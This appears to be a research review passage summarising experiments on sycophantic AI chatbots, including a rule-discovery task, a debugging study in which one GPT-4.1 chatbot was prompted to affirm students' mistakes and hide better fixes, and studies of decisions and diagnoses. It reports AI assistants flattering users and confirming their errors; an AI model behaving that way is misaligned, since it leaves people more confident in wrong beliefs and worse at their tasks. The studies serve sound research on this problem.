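With the disconfirming assistant, participants who failed to find the rule lost an average of 15.8 points of confidence, while the whole group lost 20.6. The rest of the group, mostly people who had found the rule, must therefore have lost far more, probably around 40 or 50 points. This estimate is rough because there were few such people and some participants rated their confidence without giving a usable final answer. Still, it suggests that the disconfirming assistant reduced confidence at least as much among people who ended up right as among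 those who ended up wrong. This makes some sense, since a person who has just seen the assistant disprove her guesses may not trust her next one, even when it is correct. The group's average confidence therefore moved closer to its actual accuracy, but the drop didn't indicate which individuals should doubt their answers.

### Is the default assistant as bad as the confirming one?

Batista and Griffiths conclude that an ordinary chatbot behaves indistinguishably from one told to supply confirming evidence. A non-significant difference doesn't establish that, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. So they also ran equivalence tests to check whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin.

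Batista and Griffiths set the margin at half a standard deviation of the default group's results. For the discovery rate this was 11.9 percentage points, about twice the default group's rate of 5.9%. A confirming assistant with a true rate of 17%, nearly three times the default group's, would still have been inside the margin. No rate below the default group's could have fallen outside it, because the lower limit was below zero. The 8.2-point gap between the default and disconfirming assistants, which they count as a real difference, is also smaller than the margin.

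The 90% confidence interval for the difference in discovery rates ran from 3.4 percentage points in the default assistant's favour to 8.2 points in the confirming assistant's favour. The default group's rate was 5.9%, so the confirming assistant's true rate could have been less than half or more than twice that. Still, these data make it unlikely that the default assistant is much better than the confirming one, which is probably what matters most to an ordinary user.

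The evidence that the default and confirming assistants had equivalent effects is stronger for confidence. The difference between them was 4.1 points, against an equivalence margin of 11.3, while other pairs of assistants differed by 26 to 66 points. The default assistant was much closer to the confirming one than to either of the assistants that showed people surprising triples.

But similar results don't show that the default assistant was trying to please anyone. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models play a version of Wason's game by themselves, proposing triples and being told whether each fitted a hidden rule. The models often tested triples that fitted their current guess. GPT-4o tried 0.25 incompatible triples for each compatible one, almost the same as the ratio of 0.24 among Wason's students who got their first announcement wrong.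 It found the rule in 11% of its games. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ratio of 0.66 and found the rule in 73%.

The models in these games had no user to flatter. A default assistant might therefore show a person confirming triples because language models tend to explore rules that way, in addition to or instead of any tendency to agree with people. The comparison is imperfect because the models in this study didn't know the rule, whereas Batista and Griffiths's assistant chose examples that fitted the true rule.

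The cause of the habit matters for the remedy, though not for a participant who sees 8 10 12 and grows surer of a wrong guess. If the habit comes from positive testing, training a model to flatter less may not remove it, and instructions about which examples to look for might work better. Jhaveri and colleagues found some support for this when they gave models instructions that psychologists had developed for people, such as to take one property of the last triple and construct a new triple with the opposite property. The average discovery rate rose from 42% to 56%.

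### Praise and the choice of examples

The agreeable assistant is the experiment's closest test of flattery. Its users' discovery rate was 11.8%, slightly higher than with the confirming or default assistant, but neither difference is close to significant on the inferred counts. The rate was significantly lower than with the random-sequence assistant.

So telling the chatbot to flatter people did not make them any less accurate than an ordinary chatbot did. One interpretation is that praise is harmless and only the choice of examples matters. This fits the derivation, which does not involve praise, and Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts drove certainty while validation drove enjoyment. Their experiment covered political topics and, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, so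 the result does not depend on a single company's chatbot.

The rule-discovery experiment can't show by itself whether flattery impairs reasoning, because the agreeable assistant could have differed from the others in its examples as well as its praise. An assistant told to flatter may choose triples that fit the user's guess. But if the default assistant already showed mostly confirming triples, the instruction to flatter could not have made the selection much worse. A cleaner test would give people either random or confirming triples, each with or without praise. If people who got random triples did equally well with and without praise, this would show that flattery doesn't harm accuracy in this task.

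That design would also show whether praise can keep participants confident despite contrary evidence. A participant might see the sequence 38 6 72, which contradicts her guess, but keep the guess after reading that her thinking is excellent. Confidence fell so much in Batista and Griffiths's random-sequence group that even a partial effect of praise would be easy to detect.

### No one worked alone

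All 557 participants used an assistant of some kind, so the experiment lacks a no-chat control.

Earlier research can fill the gap only tentatively. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* reports that about 20% of people solve Wason's original problem on their first attempt. This is more than three times the rate with the default assistant and more than twice the rate with the confirming one, which might suggest that both assistants made people worse.

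But the disconfirming assistant's rate was also below 20%, and an assistant that contradicts people's wrong guesses seems unlikely to make them worse at finding the rule. Differences between the tasks are a more likely explanation. Wason's students could try as many triples as they liked before announcing a rule, while Batista and Griffiths's participants had only three rounds. However, the newer task's rule might make it easier. Critics of Wason's task have argued since the 1960s that 2 4 6 misleads people by drawing attention to features such as evenness, which are irrelevant to the rule that the numbers increase. When the rule is "all even", evenness is the answer, and people only have to drop whatever else they have added to it. Because some of these differences could lower the success rate and others could raise it, 20% can't stand in for a control group's result.

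In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin argues that to learn how chatbots affect society, researchers need to compare them with whatever they replace, which might be a search engine, a friend, or nothing.

The random-sequence assistant is the right comparison for a chatbot when the user would otherwise have seen fair examples. It draws such examples from the true rule, which no friend or search engine can do reliably, but people can sometimes collect fair examples themselves. Someone who wonders whether a medicine causes headaches could look at the next twenty patients who take it, whatever happens to them. If she asks a chatbot instead, and it describes only patients with headaches, random evidence is the right comparison. If she would otherwise have searched the web for "headaches" and the name of the medicine, she would probably have found one-sided examples anyway.

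The experiment supports a worry about how ordinary chatbots choose examples, but some readers have drawn broader conclusions from it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, wrote that "essentially anyone who uses a chatbot is at risk". The experiment doesn't support that, because every participant used a chatbot, and those using one of the chatbots did five times as well as those using another.

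Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study more cautiously, as evidence that using AI may heighten confirmation bias in Wason's original task, but this still slightly overstates the findings. The experiment used a different rule from Wason's, and participants did not choose their own tests, so it did not measure whether they looked for confirming evidence. It also had no group without AI, so it could not show whether AI increased their bias.

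### Dropout and marking

With the random-sequence assistant, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% with the confirming assistant. People may have given up when the numbers stopped making sense. If those who left were the least able to find the rule, the random-sequence group would look better than it should.

Missing answers could not account for the main results. Each group had about 111 members at the start. Counting everyone without a usable answer as having failed lowers the discovery rate to about 25% with the random-sequence assistant and 5% with the default one, still nearly a fivefold gap. In the worst case for this finding, everyone missing from the default group had found the rule and everyone missing from the random-sequence group had not. The rates would then be about 25% with the random-sequence assistant and 14% with the default one, so the gap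 would shrink by more than half but remain.

Dropout also can't easily explain the confidence results. If the missing people in the random-sequence group had not changed their confidence, the average drop would have been about 48 points instead of 57. Dropout does make the estimate of final confidence less certain, because the people who left may have started less confident than those who stayed. But even if everyone who left had started at zero, the default group's average confidence would still have finished at about 53 or more, with about 6% of its members right.

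Batista and Griffiths had planned to exclude incomplete cases, but instead used a language model to recover what they could from them, to reduce the differences in completion between groups. They also changed the model used to grade the final answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was cheaper and already available at their university. They disclosed both changes, and neither seems likely to favour one assistant over another.

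The strict marking matters more, because someone who moved from "even numbers going up by two" to "increasing even numbers" had learned something from the assistant but scored the same as someone who had learned nothing. The disconfirming assistant probably produced more of these partial improvements than the confirming one, so the discovery rates may understate how much it helped. A score that gave credit for coming closer to the rule might have shown a significant difference where the preregistered comparison did not.

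### A short puzzle with a broad rule

Batista and Griffiths note that their task is abstract and has low stakes. People have no attachment to a guess about three numbers, and may give it up more easily than a political belief. But chatbot companies train their models to avoid offending people, so the models could be more sycophantic about politics than about arithmetic. People might also take more care or ask a second source when a decision could cost them money, and participants in this study had little reason to do either.

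The conversations lasted only three rounds, whereas Wason's students had up to 45 minutes and could continue after announcing a wrong rule, and 21 of the 29 eventually found the right one. In a longer experiment, people with a confirming assistant might also find the rule eventually, if they could learn that their guess was wrong. According to the derivation, more rounds without that feedback would only make them more overconfident.

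The choice of rule probably matters too, because "all even" is broader than most people's first guess. If the rule were instead "three consecutive even numbers" and a participant guessed "any three even numbers", an assistant that showed her only triples fitting both her guess and the rule would give her 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, then 4 6 8. She would soon notice the narrower pattern. So an assistant that picks only genuine examples that confirm a person's guess does the most damage when the guess is too narrow, and may help when it is too broad.

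The experiment also tested only one model, which was already old by the end of 2026. Other chatbots, or later versions of the same one, may choose their examples differently, so the figure for the default assistant could change with every release. The random-sequence result should be less sensitive to the choice of model, because it depends almost entirely on the triples people saw.

No one appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique by early December 2026. Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, are running a multi-stage experiment on how people respond to different levels of sycophancy. They doubt that the case against sycophancy is complete. A direct replication would be cheap, since the original needed only a few hundred people and a short number puzzle. The most useful addition would be a sixth group that works without an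 assistant.

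## Novices solving a technical problem with an agreeable or a correcting assistant

In the rule-discovery experiment, the assistant gave participants only number triples. Bo and colleagues instead let students ask a chatbot anything while they repaired two faulty computer programs. The students achieved an average of 4.8% of the possible improvement with a sycophantic chatbot that went along with their mistakes, while the same students achieved 49.3% with a chatbot that corrected their mistakes.

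### Two faulty programs

The 24 undergraduates knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each program trained a model to make predictions by learning from examples. One model used facts such as occupation and marital status to predict whether a person had a high income. The other used measurements such as acidity to predict whether a wine was of high quality. Bo and colleagues planted four errors in each program.

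In the income data, low earners outnumbered high earners by ten to one, so a model could be right about 90% of the time by labelling everyone a low earner. The program also let the model become so complicated that it memorised its training examples, a fault called overfitting. In a sample printout, the model classified 97% of its training examples correctly. Among new people, it found only 9% of the high earners, and only 22% of the people it labelled as high earners were correctly labelled.

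The most serious error in the wine program was a mismatch of scales. The sulphur dioxide readings were about a million times larger than the acidity readings, which distorted how the model learned from them. Rescaling the data fixes this error. A student who wants to rescale the income data is trying the wrong fix, because the income program uses a kind of model that isn't sensitive to scale.

Each student worked on one program with the sycophantic chatbot and on the other with the correcting chatbot. The researchers varied the order and which program went with which chatbot. Before each session, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program and took a short quiz about it. They then had 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot and took the quiz again.

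### A hidden model that listed the student's mistakes

Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and both depended on a second language model that the students never saw. Each question went through three steps:

1. The hidden model read the student's question alongside a list of the planted errors and some common wrong ideas about the program. It wrote down what the student seemed to believe and what the student had misunderstood.
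2. The chatbot received these notes, together with the question, the program and the conversation so far. It did not receive the list of planted errors itself, though the notes could hint at them.
3. The chatbot answered the student.

The sycophantic chatbot's system prompt told it to affirm the student's beliefs even when they were flawed, to supply code for a wrong method if asked, and never to hint at a better one. The correcting chatbot had no instructions to agree or disagree. An explicit list of the student's mistakes was enough to make GPT-4.1 correct them.

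If a student working on the income program asked whether to rescale the data, the sycophantic chatbot would praise the idea and write the code. The correcting chatbot would explain that scale doesn't matter here and suggest looking at something else.

Bo and colleagues wanted the two chatbots to differ only when a student was mistaken. To check this, they asked both chatbots 80 questions that contained a misconception and 80 open questions, such as what a certain setting does. Another language model then judged which reply was more validating and which was more accurate. The judge was not shown which chatbot had written each reply.

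| Type of question | Quality judged | Sycophantic chatbot ahead | Correcting chatbot ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | Validation | 90% | 8.75% |
| Mistaken | Accuracy | 23% | 68% |
| Open | Validation | 55% | 43% |
| Open | Accuracy | 45% | 52.5% |

The differences on open questions were not significant, and the two chatbots scored almost the same on general computer science tests. However, a human expert who judged a small subset of the open questions found the sycophantic chatbot more validating 63% of the time and the correcting one more validating only 3% of the time. The chatbots therefore probably differed somewhat in manner even when there was no mistake to agree with, but they differed in accuracy mostly on questions that contained a mistake.

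### How much the students improved the programs

Bo and colleagues scored each student's repaired model by its F1 score, which is high only if the model identifies most of the high earners (or good wines) and is usually right when it labels something as one. They then calculated how much of the gap between the faulty model's score and a fully repaired model's score the student had closed. If the faulty model scored 0.13 and the fully repaired one 0.53, a student whose model scored 0.33 would get 50%.

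The averages of 49.3% and 4.8% differed significantly (p = .003). With only 24 students, the size of the gap is uncertain, and the reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from about 17 to 72 percentage points. Results also varied widely between students, with a standard deviation of 41 points for the correcting chatbot and 63 for the sycophantic one. Because the sycophantic chatbot's average was close to zero, a spread that wide almost certainly means that some students made the program worse.

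The students asked both chatbots a similar share of mistaken questions and relied on their advice about equally often, but the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more often wrong. Over-reliance, meaning making a wrong change on the chatbot's advice, took up 47.4% of the students' work with the sycophantic chatbot and about 3% with the correcting one. Two researchers classified the sessions, and one of them had run the experiment, so they were not blind to its purpose.

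One student asked the sycophantic chatbot a mistaken question about the wine program and received irrelevant code that didn't run. The student took the reply to mean they were on the right track and spent several more turns trying and failing to fix the code. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

Correction didn't always work either. Another student thought the income model could not be overfitting because it used only six facts about each person. The correcting chatbot explained why it could, but the student ignored the suggested fix and later judged the chatbot unreliable because of that explanation.

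### Surer without more right answers

The quiz had 12 statements about the program, half of them true. Students rated each from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Bo and colleagues reversed the sign of the ratings for false statements, so that a positive score always meant a correct belief. They then calculated confidence-weighted accuracy, which is the average score, and the count of correct beliefs, which is the number of scores above zero.

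Confidence-weighted accuracy can change a lot while the count stays the same. The next table gives invented scores for four statements from the quiz about the income program. The first two are true and the last two are false.

| Statement | Before | After sycophantic chatbot | After correcting chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data are unbalanced (true) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| The main goal is a better F1 score (true) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
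| The model is not overfitting (false) | −20 | −80 | −5 |
| Unscaled data are a main problem (false) | −10 | −50 | −5 |
| **Confidence-weighted accuracy** | **10** | **−15** | **15** |
| **Correct beliefs** | **2** | **2** | **2** |

This student begins with a weak suspicion that the model isn't overfitting. She becomes nearly certain of it after the sycophantic chatbot agrees, but almost gives up the idea after the correcting chatbot disagrees. In every case, she has two correct beliefs and two wrong ones.

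In the experiment, students' confidence-weighted accuracy was significantly lower after the sycophantic chatbot than after the correcting one, but the number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly (p = .62). Confidence-weighted accuracy differed because the correcting chatbot raised it, mainly by weakening or reversing students' wrong beliefs. Unlike in the invented example, the sycophantic chatbot did not significantly change confidence-weighted accuracy. Neither chatbot significantly changed confidence in beliefs that were already correct.

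Bo and colleagues also report that students who used AI more often were less affected. They estimate that, compared with the correcting chatbot, the sycophantic one lowered final confidence-weighted accuracy by about 22 points among lighter users and about 4 among heavier users. This is weak evidence that experience protects people, because it comes from dividing 24 students into two groups, and the statistical model has no separate term for how much a student used AI. If heavier users did better with either chatbot, that advantage could partly show up in the estimates as resistance to sycophancy.

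### What the students noticed

After both sessions, the researchers asked the 24 students whether they had noticed any difference between the chatbots. Seven described something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot agreeing more or offering fewer alternatives. The other 17 did not notice the sycophancy, although each had used both chatbots within an hour and a half. Five of them mentioned other differences, such as formatting or tone, and 12 noticed none.

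Some participants blamed themselves. One student thought the session with the sycophantic chatbot had gone badly because they had asked uninformed questions. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because nobody had asked it for any. People who explain bad advice this way have no reason to trust the chatbot less next time. This makes it harder for them to learn to correct for its slant, which Conlon and Schwardmann's model requires them to do.

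The students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. However, they gave the correcting chatbot significantly higher ratings for suggesting alternative ideas and thought they had improved the program more with it. People might notice more of a difference over weeks of use than in fifteen minutes.

### Harm from agreement or help from correction

The gap of 44.5 percentage points between the chatbots could reflect harm from agreement, help from correction, or both. The experiment had no control group working without a chatbot, so it can't separate the two effects.

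The quiz results suggest that much of the gap came from the correcting chatbot helping students, because their beliefs improved with it and stayed about the same with the agreeable one. But how students spent their time suggests that the agreeable chatbot also did some harm, since someone who spends most of a session on irrelevant code has less time to look for the actual error.

The correcting chatbot received notes from a model that had seen the answers, an advantage few assistants have. Bo and colleagues compare it to a homework tutor with access to the solutions. An ordinary chatbot would have to find the program's errors on its own before it could correct anyone. The sycophantic chatbot was also unusual, because it received a list of the student's mistakes with instructions to conceal them. Ordinary assistants are much less extreme. In *Check My Work?* (2025), models answered questions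 less accurately when a student mentioned a wrong answer, but the largest drop was 15 percentage points, in the smallest model tested. Bo and colleagues' two chatbots therefore probably differed more than any two assistants a student could choose from.

The researchers also told students to start by stating their own hypotheses. In pilot sessions, people had asked things like "tell me what's wrong with the code", which revealed little about their beliefs, and the two chatbots then behaved similarly. The result therefore applies to people who state a theory, since someone who only pastes in a program and asks for help would give a sycophantic assistant less to agree with.

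### Correcting myths about psychology

A larger experiment gives a better idea of how much correction can help. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, recruited 375 adults who believed at least one of 16 myths about psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Participants rated each myth from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) and explained why they believed the one they had rated highest. They rated that myth about 91 on average.

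One group then had a three-round conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against the myth using the reasons the person had given. A second group read a textbook-style passage of similar length about the same myth. A third had a neutral conversation with Claude about their healthcare system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs.

| Average belief in the myth | Before | Straight after | After 10 days | After 2 months |
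|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting conversation | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Neutral conversation | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

These averages cover only the people who completed every stage. Among all 375 people, after adjusting for initial belief, those who had the correcting conversation were 37 points less convinced immediately afterwards than those who had the neutral one. Those who read the textbook passage were 27 points less convinced than the neutral group, which is nearly three-quarters of the benefit of the correcting conversation. The correcting conversation reduced belief by about 10 points more than the textbook passage did (p = .013).

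The gap in the raw averages between the conversation and the textbook hardly changed, from 9.9 points straight afterwards to 9.4 two months later. It was no longer significant at two months because a smaller sample and more variable answers made the estimate less certain. Corbett and Tangen describe the two as converging, but the advantage may well have lasted. The clearest change was in the neutral group, whose belief fell by 10 points without any correction. This may be regression to the mean, since the researchers picked each person's highest rating, which was likely to be a little above that person's usual rating.

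The experiment shows that correction alone can produce a large gap between two assistants. It doesn't measure the effect of sycophancy, because the neutral chatbot never discussed the myth, so it had no chance to agree with it. Another limitation is that every belief the experiment targeted was false, so an assistant that argued against whatever people believed would have looked just as good.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) discusses the objection that strong correction can put learners off. That did not happen in this experiment. People rated their engagement at 85 out of 100 after the correcting conversation, 82 after the neutral one and 75 after the textbook. The difference between the two conversations was not significant. But correcting one myth did not make people doubt the other 15.

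### Contradiction is not correction

The assistant's effect depends on whether it disagrees when the user is wrong. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants' accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0% with an AI that was always right. The AI agreed with participants who were right and contradicted those who were wrong.

In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 participants read short descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. They then heard a scripted recommendation, presented as coming from an AI, that either confirmed or contradicted their choice, regardless of who was right. Participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time after a contradiction and 1.2% of the time after a confirmation. They also became more confident after a confirmation.

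The researchers did not score the diagnoses for correctness, so the experiment can't show whether agreement made people less accurate. But the rates suggest that an assistant that always confirms would leave accuracy almost unchanged and make everyone more confident, much as Batista and Griffiths's derivation predicts for a sycophantic assistant.

An assistant that always contradicts people could be worse than one that always agrees. Suppose 60 of 100 people start with the right diagnosis, and the assistant recommends one of the other two diagnoses at random. If 45.7% of people accept its recommendation whether or not they were right, about 27 give up a right answer and about nine find one, which leaves about 42 people right. Bo and colleagues' chatbot helped because it had information about what was wrong with the program, which a chatbot told to disagree might not have.

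An assistant that isn't sycophantic can also confirm a user's mistake by coincidence. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig et al., 2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The closer the AI came to an expert's mistaken figure, the more closely the expert followed it. The paper also describes an earlier study of ear infections, in which almost no doctors revised a wrong diagnosis that an AI had confirmed. Those cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. A second opinion is of little use when it repeats the mistakes of the first, as a sycophantic assistant does by design.

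One remedy is to have the assistant form its opinion separately from the user. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the AI and the clinician each made a diagnosis independently, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were right 85% of the time when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, but the difference was not significant. The trial did not include a version where the AI deferred to the clinician, so it can't show how much of this accuracy came from the AI's independence.

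### Ordinary chatbots that repeat a user's mistakes

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) looked for the same problem in an ordinary chatbot. Sixty people ranked items in survival scenarios, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final version, which the researchers compared with experts' rankings. For every four wrong items in a person's first list, the chatbot's recommended list contained about one more wrong item. When the chatbot repeated a larger share of someone's mistakes, that person's final ranking tended to be worse.

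This is a correlation, since nobody assigned people to a chatbot that repeated more or fewer mistakes. Koyuturk and colleagues also point out that the chatbot may have repeated items just because they were already in the conversation. The effect on the user is much the same, because the chatbot's apparent advice still repeats her own error.

Halfway through, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to learn ways to reduce sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a question and asking for criticism. The others learned general tips for writing prompts. After the sycophancy training, the chatbot was much less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the user had. But it repeated wrong items about as often as before, and the training did not significantly improve people's final rankings.

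### Emails, where agreeableness made little difference

Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 198 people to one of four assistants, including a default one, that ranged from putting accuracy first to putting agreement first. Participants wrote two emails, one complaining about a wrong pair of headphones and one about noisy neighbours. The assistant gave feedback on each draft but could not rewrite it, and a language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5.

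Emails improved by an average of 0.24 to 0.34 points, depending on the assistant, and their final quality did not differ significantly between assistants (p = .959). The estimates are fairly precise. Compared with the default assistant, the most sycophantic one could plausibly have left emails anywhere from about 0.1 points worse to 0.2 points better. People added about 15 words to their drafts with the accuracy-first assistant and about 7 with a mildly sycophantic one, but the extra words did not lead to higher grades.

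This result is compatible with the large gap in the debugging experiment because agreement can affect the two tasks differently. A student who is wrong about why a program fails will keep repairing the wrong part until something changes her mind. The participants complaining about headphones had no mistaken theory for an assistant to confirm. They knew what had happened and what they wanted, and an assistant could praise a draft and still suggest adding the order number. Naveed and Fain add that the emails may have been too easy to reveal large differences.

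## Experiments that compare an assistant with no assistant

The rule-discovery and debugging experiments had no group that worked alone, but Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbots with a no-chat control. Their participants came slightly closer to the right answer after talking to an ordinary chatbot than with no chat, even though the chatbot favoured the view they already leaned towards. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic did not detectably reduce accuracy either, but it made people more confident that their initial leaning was right.

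### Thirty decisions

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults through Prolific. Each person did ten tasks, drawn at random from 30 that Enke and three other economists had compiled for another study. Using an existing list kept Conlon and Schwardmann from choosing tasks that would favour one result. In one task, people split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, and in another they decided how much of $3 to give a stranger. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the decision could affect someone's pay.

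Each task had four steps:

1. The participant read the task and answered two questions to check that she understood it.
2. She chose which of two directions she was leaning in, such as "invest more in the ETF" or "keep more in savings".
3. Chance decided whether she had no chat, a chat with the baseline chatbot, or a chat with the more sycophantic one.
4. She made her final decision and rated how certain she was about it.

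Each participant did at least three tasks under each condition. The baseline chatbot was a default assistant whose sycophancy was fairly typical of the 102 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested. Half of the chats used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other half used GPT-5.2.

The chatbots' only information about a task came from what the participant wrote. Participants started with a ready-made message that described the task and said which answer they leaned towards. Only 14% of them edited it, so the chatbot was nearly always told which answer the participant favoured. Chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes.

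### Two tasks with right answers

Seven of the thirty tasks had a correct answer. One involved two bags of marbles, a Red Bag in which 60% of the marbles are red and a Blue Bag in which 40% are red. Someone picks a bag at random, with the Blue Bag twice as likely to be picked, and draws a red marble from it. Participants estimated the probability that the marble came from the Red Bag, and could earn $3 for an estimate within five percentage points of the correct answer.

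Over 300 rounds, the Blue Bag would on average come up 200 times and yield 80 red marbles, and the Red Bag would come up 100 times and yield 60. So 60 of the 140 red marbles would come from the Red Bag, and the right answer is about 43%. People might say 60% if they think only about the marble, or 33% if they think only about how the bag was picked.

A chatbot could mislead a person here without saying anything false. If she leans towards the Red Bag, it can point out that a marble drawn from that bag is more likely to be red. Unless the chatbot adds that the Blue Bag was twice as likely to begin with, her estimate for the Red Bag will probably stay too high.

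In another task, participants estimated the tax on an income of $50,000. The federal rate was 10% on the first $20,000 and 20% on the rest, and the state rate was 5% on the whole income. The total is $2,000 + $6,000 + $2,500, or $10,500. Someone who applied the 20% federal rate to the whole income would get $12,500.

Slanted arguments can do less harm in the tax task, because a chatbot that has the correct rates can calculate the answer. It could still praise a person's hunch that taxes take a large share before giving her the right figure.

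### What the chatbots told people

Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that might come up across the thirty tasks. They then had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, mark which ones the chatbot raised in each of about 10,000 chats. Claude Sonnet 4's judgements matched those of human raters 79% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the human raters themselves.

On average, 62% of the arguments in a baseline chat supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% in the more sycophantic chats. In all thirty tasks, the baseline chatbot also agreed with people more than it disagreed and flattered them more than it criticised them.

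But more than a third of the baseline chatbot's arguments went against what the participant was inclined to do. For example, one participant was deciding how many counting jobs to take on at 25 cents each, and leaned towards taking more. The chatbot agreed that this could boost earnings. When the participant mentioned doing 20 jobs, the chatbot replied that this would pay $5 for 20 to 40 minutes of work and asked whether that felt worth it, and the participant settled on ten.

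Another participant leaned towards taking fewer jobs and got the more sycophantic chatbot. It called this sensible, agreed that tedious work drains energy, and told the person to trust that instinct. It gave no reasons to take more, and the person took four jobs.

### People with opposite leanings moved closer together

The main analysis compares people who leaned up, meaning towards a higher number or a particular option, with people who leaned down. Conlon and Schwardmann first measured how far apart the two groups ended up without a chat, then estimated separately how much a chat moved each group. A chat drives the groups apart if it moves the first up and the second down, and brings them closer together if it does the reverse.

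To combine results measured in dollars, percentages and hours, the researchers divided every choice by the standard deviation of that task's choices in the no-chat control, which measures how widely those choices varied. Suppose the standard deviation in the investment task was $200. Without a chat, people who leaned towards the fund would invest about $206 more than people who leaned towards savings. After a baseline chat, those who leaned towards the fund would invest about $23 less than without a chat, and those who leaned towards savings about $21 more, so the gap would shrink to about $162.

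| | No chat | Baseline chat | More sycophantic chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments supporting the leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between opposite leanings (standard deviations) | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Change from no chat | – | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| 95% confidence interval for the change | – | −0.28 to −0.15 | −0.10 to +0.04 |

The baseline chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. The more sycophantic one had no significant effect compared with no chat, and the confidence interval makes it unlikely that it widened the average gap by more than a few hundredths of a standard deviation. The two chatbots' effects differed (p < .001), so the extra sycophancy cancelled nearly all of the narrowing that the baseline chatbot produced.

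The headline estimate of convergence, 0.22 standard deviations, is probably a little too high. In three of the tasks, people chose between two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not. If nearly everyone who leans towards cooperating chooses to cooperate, random changes of mind make the groups look more alike. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with ratings of how sure people were, the convergence fell to 0.14 standard deviations but remained highly significant.

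The baseline chat brought people's answers closer together in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the effect was at least marginally significant in only ten. Only one task, in which people said how much they would pay for coffee, came close to a significant effect in the other direction. Convergence did not differ reliably between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a right answer.

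Participants used both chatbots, so the baseline one might have seemed critical only by contrast with the other. In that case the effect should have been weak at first and grown later. It was 0.18 standard deviations in the first five tasks and 0.24 in the last five, which is not a significant difference. (The text of the paper misprints the first figure as 1.79.)

The choice of model made more difference. With the more sycophantic prompt, GPT-4o still brought people about 0.09 standard deviations closer together, while GPT-5.2 moved them 0.03 further apart, a change that was not significant. The difference between the models was significant, so the same instruction may do more harm in one chatbot than in another.

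### What the experts expected

After reading a description of the experiment and its thirty tasks, 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields forecast the results. About 85% correctly expected the baseline chatbot to be sycophantic. Assuming that it was, 82% predicted that it would drive people further apart, and only 10% expected convergence as large as Conlon and Schwardmann found.

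Most of the experts who did predict convergence seem to have done so for the wrong reason. Nearly three-quarters of them expected sycophancy to backfire, perhaps because people would notice the flattery and reconsider. If they had been right, more sycophancy would have produced more convergence, but it produced less. Only 2.4% of the experts predicted both that the baseline chat would bring people together and that extra sycophancy would work against this.

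Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the survey asked about sycophancy just before it asked for the forecasts, which may have made people think more about the danger. The 110 experts who went on to make predictions for individual tasks forecast an average widening of 0.08 standard deviations. They had the direction wrong, but few of them seem to have expected serious harm.

### Accuracy and confidence

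People's decisions can become more alike without getting better. If a generous person and a stingy person both end up giving a stranger a moderate sum, neither has clearly made a better decision. We can judge improvement only on the seven tasks with right answers, where Conlon and Schwardmann measured how far each person's answer was from the correct one.

The simple comparison uses the average of these errors in each condition, while the adjusted comparison allows for some tasks being harder and some people being better at them. All figures are changes from the no-chat control, in standard deviations.

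| Tasks with right answers | Baseline chat | More sycophantic chat |
|---|---|---|
| Error, simple comparison | −0.12 (significant) | −0.10 (significant) |
| Error, adjusted comparison | −0.12 (significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Certainty, simple comparison | +0.16 (significant) | +0.17 (significant) |
| Certainty, adjusted comparison | +0.14 (significant) | +0.17 (significant) |

The baseline chat made people more accurate and more certain, whether or not the analysis adjusts for the person. The more sycophantic chat raised their certainty by at least as much, but whether it improved their accuracy depends on the analysis. Neither analysis is clearly the right one. Adjusting for the person usually makes an estimate more precise, but the average participant did only two or three of these seven tasks, so there was little to compare within each person, and the adjusted estimates are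 less precise.

The more sycophantic chatbot raised people's confidence compared with no chat, but did not reliably improve their accuracy. It did not significantly raise confidence on these tasks compared with the baseline chatbot (p = .54 in the adjusted analysis), and there was only weak evidence that it made people less accurate than the baseline did (p = .09).

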